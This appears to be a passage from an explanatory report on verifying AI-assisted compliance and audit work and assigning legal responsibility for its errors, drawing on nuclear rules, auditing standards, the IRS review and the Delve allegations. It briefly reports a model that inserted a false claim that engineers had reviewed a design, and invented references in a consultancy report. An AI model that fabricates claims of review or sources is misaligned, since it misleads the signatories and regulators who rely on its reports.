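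| **Macabacus** | Its own users in finance and professional services | 23% have a named reviewer, an approved tool list, an accuracy check and a brand check |

These results are self-reported. As with the surveys of AI adoption, most of the sponsors have a commercial interest, and the questions differ between surveys. A worker who asks a chatbot to reword an email has little to verify, but a compliance team that acts on a wrong account of the law could break the law.

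Surveys about company policy show better results. In its survey of financial firms, ACA Group found that 60% had ongoing human review of AI output and another 26% reviewed it ad hoc, but only 38% had a formal programme to test or validate it. While 81% of respondents thought their oversight matched the risk, just 51% were confident they could produce records of it at short notice.

### The claim about fines

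Compliance teams that skip checks on AI output are nearly three times as likely to report a regulatory fine, according to *Compliance teams failing to check their own AI outputs, says report* (Hodge, 2026). The figure appears to come from the Enhesa survey, which EHS Today covered under a headline that presents the link as cause and effect, *Skipping AI Review of Compliance Results in Higher Fines* (2026). Enhesa has an interest in readers drawing that conclusion. Its chief executive wrote the TechRadar article on answers that are 95% right, and its legal innovation manager's presentation, *From legal complexity to clarity* (Rolim, 2025), promotes "Human expertise, enhanced by AI".

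The link could arise even if checking had no effect on fines. A company that operates in 40 countries has more rules to break than one that operates in three, and its compliance team may also be too busy to check everything. Suppose 40% of teams at the widely spread companies report a fine, compared with 5% at the others, whether or not they check AI output:

| | Teams that skip checks | Fined | Teams that check | Fined |
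|---|---|---|---|---|
| **40 countries** | 80 | 32 | 20 | 8 |
| **3 countries** | 20 | 1 | 80 | 4 |
| **Total** | 100 | 33 | 100 | 12 |

In this invented example, teams that skip checks are 2.75 times as likely to report a fine, although skipping checks caused none of the fines.

A company might also have paid a fine first and then bought AI tools because its compliance team could not keep up. People who admit to skipping checks may be more willing to admit to a fine. And "nearly three times" could mean 3% against 1% or 60% against 20%, which would have very different implications for how much a company should spend on review.

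It is still plausible that unchecked guidance leads to some fines. Researchers could test this by counting how many fines were for mistakes that came from AI output and that a reviewer could have caught. A company could also randomly assign AI-drafted guidance to normal use or expert review, then have independent experts count the errors left in each group. This would give an answer much sooner than waiting for fines, and the company could correct the errors before anyone acted on them.

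## Who answers for the result

Even careful reviewers let some errors through, so somebody has to answer for the ones that cause harm. Software can't pay a fine, lose a licence or give evidence in court, so the duty falls on the people and organisations that prepare, review, sign, audit, commission and approve the work, and sometimes on the supplier of the tool. Most of the rules are older than language models and apply whatever tools people use.

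### The applicant and the person who signs

In US nuclear regulation, 10 CFR 50.9 requires the information an applicant or licensee gives the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to be "complete and accurate in all material respects". The same standard covers the records a licensee must keep. An error is material if it could influence the regulator's decision, so a misspelt building name would rarely be material, but a leakage limit nearly twice the true one would be.

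The rule does not mention AI and does not depend on intent. Suppose a model adds a sentence claiming that engineers reviewed a design, as happened in the Idaho trials, and the company submits it. If the claim is material, the company has broken the rule, even if every employee believed it. Leaving out a material fact breaks the rule too. A company that discovers information with significant implications for public safety must also notify the NRC within two working days.

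The NRC's quality assurance rules, in Appendix B to the same part of the regulations, let an applicant give quality work to contractors and consultants but keep the applicant responsible for it. They also require someone other than the original designer to check a design. The rules date from 1970 and use the phrase "individuals or groups". On a plain reading, a model is neither, so a company that used a second model as its only independent checker would be taking a legal risk.

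An officer of the company signs the licence application under oath or affirmation. 10 CFR 50.5 prohibits employees, contractors and suppliers from deliberately submitting information they know to be materially incomplete or inaccurate. An officer who honestly believed a fabricated sentence would not have broken that rule, although the company would still have broken 10 CFR 50.9. An engineer who made an honest mistake in reviewing the draft is in a similar position, and usually answers to the employer, which answers to the regulator.

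The regulator may use AI on the same documents. NRC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) lists stronger review of complex licence applications among the benefits of AI. It uses the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" under a September executive order. If the NRC's software misses an error, the applicant is still responsible for the false statement. The NRC is responsible for its decision to grant the licence, and people with a sufficient stake can challenge that decision in court.

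### What the auditing standards require

Auditors work under separate rules. The main ones appear below alongside the nuclear rule and the US government's policy on its own use of AI.

| Text | Who has to follow it | Main requirement | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **10 CFR 50.9** | US nuclear applicants and licensees | Complete and accurate information | Neutral about tools |
| **PCAOB standards** | Auditors of companies listed in the US | Sufficient appropriate evidence | Cover software analysis in general |
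| **International Standards on Auditing** | Auditors in countries that use them | Sufficient appropriate evidence | Cover automated tools in general |
| **Yellow Book** | Auditors of many US public bodies and programmes | Independence, and evidence for every finding | Neutral about tools |
| **UK Financial Reporting Council guidance** | UK audit firms, as advice | Suitable documentation of AI tools | Addresses AI directly |
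| **Memorandum M-25-21** | US federal agencies | Safeguards for high-impact AI | Addresses AI directly |

The PCAOB, which oversees the auditors of US-listed companies, requires evidence to be sufficient (there is enough of it) and appropriate (it is relevant and reliable). When auditors use information produced by the company, they must test its accuracy and completeness, or the company's controls over both. For example, matching the food company's emissions figures to its invoices would test accuracy but not completeness.

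In 2024, the PCAOB added requirements for audits that use software to analyse electronic data. For instance, if a bank statement reaches the auditor as a file from the company instead of directly from the bank, the auditor has to consider whether the company could have changed it. These requirements are not specific to language models, but they matter for an agent that gathers evidence from a client's systems.

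International standards make one person, the engagement partner, responsible for the quality of the whole audit. Their guidance on managing quality explicitly warns auditors about automation bias. The Yellow Book, the US government's auditing standards, requires auditors to consider whether data from a computer system are reliable enough for the purpose. When a model reports "requirement met", the evidence is the test sheet or reading behind that report, and the auditor has to be able to produce it. None of these standards lets an auditor treat the model's report as evidence by itself.

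In June 2025, Britain's Financial Reporting Council (FRC) published guidance on documenting AI tools, including a worked example of a tool that flags unusual accounting entries. It also reviewed how the six largest audit firms approve automated tools. The firms had approval procedures but generally did not formally measure the tools' effect on audit quality, so they could not show that the tools improved audits. The FRC has since added guidance on generative and agentic AI. The guidance creates no new duties, so a firm that ignored it could face enforcement action only if its audit fell short of the binding standards.

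### The US rules for high-impact AI

For US federal agencies, the most direct rules are in M-25-21, a memo issued by the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) in April 2025. It applies to "high-impact" AI. According to Akin Gump's *OMB Issues Memorandum on Accelerating Federal Use of AI*, this means AI whose output is a "principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, binding or otherwise significant effect on rights or safety.

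That definition resembles the FDA's combination of influence and consequence, and an agency could be tempted to understate the influence. Suppose an agent ranks tax returns and staff examine only the top 1,000. Nobody examines the return ranked 1,001, and its rank is the sole reason. The agency might still argue that the ranking is just advice, because a person makes each final decision.

JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies* lists testing before deployment, continued monitoring, human oversight and public accountability among the required safeguards. Agencies had 365 days to document that they complied. They must also write an impact assessment for each high-impact use, covering its purpose, the quality of its data and its possible effects. An agency must safely stop any use that doesn't meet the requirements.

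In September 2026, the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which audits the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS), published a review of five such uses. All five help the IRS decide which cases to work on. According to an earlier TIGTA audit (2025), the IRS hopes better selection will reduce the burden on taxpayers who comply. A bad selection model would increase that burden by sending examiners to people who owe nothing.

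ExecutiveGov (2026) reports the results:

| Record | Uses that had it |
|---|---|
| **Impact assessment** | 3 of 5, all written under earlier guidance |
| **Documents on testing data quality** | 1 of 5 |

IRS staff told the inspector general that they had checked the data and found it suitable. Managers agreed that written, standard procedures would help but had not made them a priority, according to FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds*. The staff may well be right, but the five uses take their data from a warehouse whose internal web page advises users not to rely on it in place of the source systems for operational decisions. A record of who checked what would therefore be especially useful.

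Under PCAOB standards, a spoken explanation can clarify written evidence but is not persuasive evidence on its own. Those standards do not apply to IRS data scientists, but the rule is sensible here too. If the scientist who checked the data leaves, the IRS no longer has even a spoken explanation.

The review does not show that any of the five models selected the wrong taxpayers, and five uses are too few to represent the 225 in the agency's inventory at the end of 2025. The IRS accepted both recommendations, introduced standard data checks in July, and promised to finish the impact assessments by November 2026, about seven months after the deadline. IRS managers said that in July they were still waiting for the Treasury to explain how to apply the memorandum. Neither ExecutiveGov nor FedScoop reports that the IRS suspended any of the five uses in the meantime, or that it had a waiver.

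Outsiders would have had trouble finding these gaps. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the audit office that serves Congress, counted 126 active AI uses at the IRS in June 2025, of which 65 were either too sensitive for public reporting or exempt from it as research. The IRS has good reasons not to tell tax evaders how it selects returns, but taxpayers cannot question a system they have never heard of, so they depend on an inspector who has access to it.

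### The Delve allegations

Delve, an American start-up, sells software that helps companies prepare for security audits. Many of its customers wanted a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm gives its opinion on how a company protects the data it holds. A Type II report covers how well the protections worked over a period, such as six months. Businesses often ask a supplier for one before they share data with it.

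In March 2026, DeepDelver, an anonymous writer who claimed to work for one of Delve's customers, accused the company of faking compliance. DeepDelver (2026) alleged in *Delve* that the company wrote the auditors' tests and conclusions before any independent review, and that audit firms signed them without doing their own work. DeepDelver also described forms pre-filled with minutes of board meetings that never took place. According to the post, a public page listing the customer's security measures was complete before the customer had done anything.

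The accusations drew on a leaked spreadsheet that linked to hundreds of reports. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) reports that 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports contained nearly identical passages, including the same grammatical errors. The auditor's conclusions were identical in all 259 Type II reports, with the same word missing from one sentence.

Delve denied the allegations. It said it does not issue audit reports, independent auditors are responsible for the opinions, and the supposed fake evidence was standard templates. In April, its chief executive blamed a malicious actor who had bought the service under false pretences and taken company data, according to Hindustan Times' *Indian-origin founder breaks silence on allegations against startup Delve*. He also said that Delve "grew too fast and fell short of our own standard". The company announced a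 new auditor network and offered every customer a free repeat audit. The start-up investor Y Combinator parted ways with Delve, and Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* names three customers that said they were moving to competitors.

The apology is not an admission of fraud, and the split and the departures don't prove fraud. On 4 April, Analytics Drift reported that no regulator or professional body had taken formal action. In May, Fortune's *Greenboard raises $15.5 million Series A to keep compliance from slowing down* (2026) still described the matter as allegations. There seems to have been no ruling or charge since.

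The identical wording is weaker evidence than it looks. Auditors use standard language for their opinions, and a shared typing error shows only that the reports came from the same template. An auditor could start from a template and still test every control. The allegation about timing is more serious. If a Type II report covers January to June and someone wrote "no exceptions found" in March, that conclusion cannot rest on tests of April, May and June. But the text might have been a placeholder that the auditor later confirmed. The auditors' working papers would settle this, because they should show who tested which control, on what date and with what result.

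AI may have had little to do with the alleged deception. Delve advertised AI agents, but DeepDelver said the product contained hardly any AI and that customers mostly clicked through templates. Delve replied that it ran more than 600 automated tests. If the allegations are true, ordinary forms were enough to produce convincing evidence of work that nobody did. A language model could make the same deception harder to detect, because it could write different minutes for each customer without repeating the same typing errors.

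### When one system prepares the evidence and judges it

An audit is useful because the auditor may find something the preparer overlooked or hid. This is much less likely if the same system does both jobs, even if everyone involved is honest.

Suppose a compliance platform misreads the reactor pump's 31-day test interval as "monthly". It collects one test sheet for each calendar month, then writes an audit test that checks for one sheet per month. The sheets pass because the audit test contains the same mistake as the evidence. An auditor who started from the licence would instead count the days between pump tests.

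Accountants call the risk that people will judge their own work poorly a self-review threat. The Yellow Book prohibits auditors from taking on management's responsibilities at the body they audit, and American attestation standards require a similar separation for SOC 2 work. Under the international ethics code for accountants, a firm that sells or licenses software that does work for an audit client has to consider the same threats as if its staff had done the work. An auditor therefore can't avoid the problem by letting a program prepare the client's evidence.

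Financial ties can compromise an auditor's independence even if the software works well. In RISCPoint's *The SOC 2 Industry Is Facing an Arthur Andersen Moment* (2026), an executive argues that accountants must not sign reports on controls built with a tool in which they have a financial interest. He claims that a growing number of audit firms own shares in such platforms, but the press release gives no count. RISCPoint sells compliance services that compete with cheap automated ones, but the concern is reasonable because an auditor who fails a platform's customers would reduce the value of the auditor's own shares. A platform that sends an audit firm most of its clients could exert similar pressure even if the firm owned no shares in it.

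An auditor can use settings and test records collected by a compliance platform after checking that they are complete and unaltered. But the auditor should decide what to test, take at least some evidence directly from the source, and write the conclusion after seeing the results. IANS advises customers to get written confirmation that the auditor designed and carried out the tests, and to ask the platform what the auditor can see and when.

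IANS also suggests picking five to ten controls at random and checking that the evidence exists. This takes perhaps an afternoon and works well for detecting widespread fabrication. A check of five has about a 97% chance of finding a missing control if half the listed controls are missing, but a check of ten has only a 20% chance if one of 50 listed controls is missing.

### What a tool supplier can be held to

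According to Infinity Compliance, Delve compared itself to tax preparation software and stated, "We have never signed an audit report." The comparison works only when the customer supplies the facts. A taxpayer who enters a false income can't blame the program that added up the figures. But if a program also supplies facts, such as the minutes of a meeting, its maker has contributed to any false statement that follows. The customer who accepts those minutes is still responsible for them.

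ICAEW reports that British regulators describe a "many hands" problem with AI agents, in which one company builds the model, another builds the product and a third uses it. Legal responsibility stays with the user, but the regulators see a role for all three. The model company can provide logging and emergency shutdown, the product company can adapt these to the task, and the user can supervise the agent and report problems.

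Whether the buyer can recover its losses from the supplier depends largely on their contract. Suppliers often limit what they will pay, for instance to one year's fees, which would be very little compared with the cost of a reactor shutdown. A buyer with enough bargaining power can ask for a higher limit. A buyer without it should choose a task where it could afford the loss.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive may soon give injured people a more direct claim. It treats software as a product and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A patient could claim against the maker of a defective tool without proving negligence. The patient would still have to show that the defect caused the injury, although courts can order companies to disclose evidence and can presume some facts in difficult cases. A ministry that paid for a bad report couldn't claim, because the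 directive compensates only individuals, mainly for injury, property damage and lost data.

### Contract terms after the Deloitte reports

The invented references in Deloitte's report for the Australian employment department exposed gaps that a commissioning body can close in its next contract. The government's Digital Transformation Agency had already published model clauses on suppliers' use of AI, including clauses on notifying the buyer. General wording of this kind may not be enough. More specific terms could look like this:

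| Contract term | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|
| **The supplier lists every task for which it uses AI, including editing and formatting** | The agreed use of AI did not cover the citations |
| **A named person checks every source after the last edit and hands over the results** | Errors entered just before publication |
| **The supplier discloses the cause of any error in writing by a fixed deadline** | Deloitte and the department disagreed about what it had disclosed |
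| **The supplier keeps prompts, outputs and model versions for an agreed period** | A later dispute may depend on them |
| **Each corrected version lists every change** | Readers now have three versions to tell apart |
| **The buyer can withhold payment or have another firm redo the work at the supplier's expense** | Deloitte repaid about 22% of the price |

The last term matters because a refund based on the final instalment is unrelated to the damage. Repaying 22% might be generous for a few wrong footnotes in a sound analysis, but far too little for a false finding that a department was obeying the law. An independent check of the findings would cost more, but the department would then know whether it could still use the report.

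The department also had responsibilities, because it accepted and published the report. A commissioning body should at least run the quick source checks itself before it makes the final payment. If it later bases a decision on the report, it has to defend that decision to parliament, the state auditor or a court, and it can't pass this duty to a consultant.

Disclosure to readers should be specific, for example "GPT-5.5 sorted 2,000 interview answers, and two researchers independently labelled 200 of them". Buyers also need to avoid paying suppliers less for disclosing their use of AI, because fewer suppliers will disclose it if those that keep quiet are paid in full. Disclosure does not make the reader responsible for errors, because a welfare claimant who reads the notice still has no access to the code.

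The PCAOB requires audit firms to keep their documentation for seven years, in enough detail for an experienced outside auditor to understand who did what and who reviewed it. International standards normally set a minimum of five years. A supplier may retire a model long before then, which is another reason to save the model's outputs when they are produced.

Errors found after publication also create duties. Under PCAOB standards, auditors who learn of facts that existed at the date of their report and would have changed it must make sure that anyone still relying on the report finds out. They normally do this by having the client issue a correction. Replacing a file on a website would not alert a lender who downloaded the first version. An organisation that publishes AI-assisted findings should therefore keep a list of the main recipients and tell them directly about any serious correction.

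### Redress for people who are harmed

A refund goes to the buyer, not to the people the error affected. When an AI-enabled decision affects someone, M-25-21 requires agencies to provide timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate. EU data protection law similarly lets people ask for a person to intervene, give their own view and contest the result when a machine alone makes a significant decision about them.

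These rights work best for false fails. A care home that an inspector wrongly fails will receive a letter, see the reason and appeal. Nobody appeals against a false pass, because the home has no reason to complain and its residents may never learn that an agent overlooked missing staff records. Counting successful appeals would therefore mislead a regulator about its agent, because the count leaves out the errors most likely to hurt people. The regulator has to look for false passes itself by re-examining a random sample of the cases that passed.

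Even someone who knows about a decision may struggle to contest it. According to ICAEW, the British regulators warn that multi-agent systems can make it hard to trace how a decision came about. An appeal officer needs the agent's sources and steps, and the authority and time to reach a different answer. An officer who sees only the agent's summary is likely to repeat the first decision.

Where many people could be harmed at once, compensation should not depend on establishing whose software failed. The US Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires operators of large reactors to carry insurance and contribute to a shared pool that covers liability for nuclear accidents, whether the operator or a contractor was at fault. A family living near a plant would not have to show whether the error came from the model, the company that adapted it or the engineer who approved its output. Most public services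 have no comparable arrangement, so people harmed by an undetected fault in a hospital usually have to prove negligence or rely on a public compensation scheme.

### Whether a signature settles accountability

Many organisations assign responsibility by having a person sign the document. A signature gives the regulator a name, and it gives the signatory a strong reason to ask questions before the document goes out. It also prevents the model company, the product company and the user from each blaming the others. The signatory can refuse to sign, which often forces a company to fix a problem that everyone else had ignored.

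The main objection is that the signatory may have had no realistic way to find the error. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone" because the nearest human absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. Suppose a director has four hours to approve a safety report with 500 claims, and each claim takes six minutes to check. The director can check only 40 of them. If the report contains one error and the director picks claims at random, the chance of finding it is 8%. Blaming the director for missing it would not make the next report safer.

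Before AI, directors signed reports without checking every claim themselves. They relied on engineers who had each written and checked a part of the report and could explain it. An agent can replace many of those engineers. The director still signs, but much less checking has been done, and the regulator can't tell that from the report.

US law on company accounts suggests a fairer arrangement. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, chief executives and finance chiefs certify that, to their knowledge, a report contains no material false statement. They also certify that they are responsible for the company's internal controls and have evaluated them, so they answer for the process as well as for what they knew. Similarly, the director could answer for whether the agent passed its tests, whether qualified people checked the important claims and whether anyone ignored a warning. The company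 would still answer for the accuracy of the whole report, including errors the director could not have found.

One weakness of this arrangement is that evidence of a good process can also be false. The Delve allegations concern such false evidence. A company could also give its director a page of reassuring figures and no time to question them. Regulators can reduce this risk by requiring the director's statement to be specific enough to test. For example, the director might certify that two named engineers compared all 50 safety limits with their sources and checked 50 other claims at random, and that the agent's version had not changed since its last test. An inspector could then ask for the engineers' notes. If there were none, the director would have signed a false statement about something that was easy to check.
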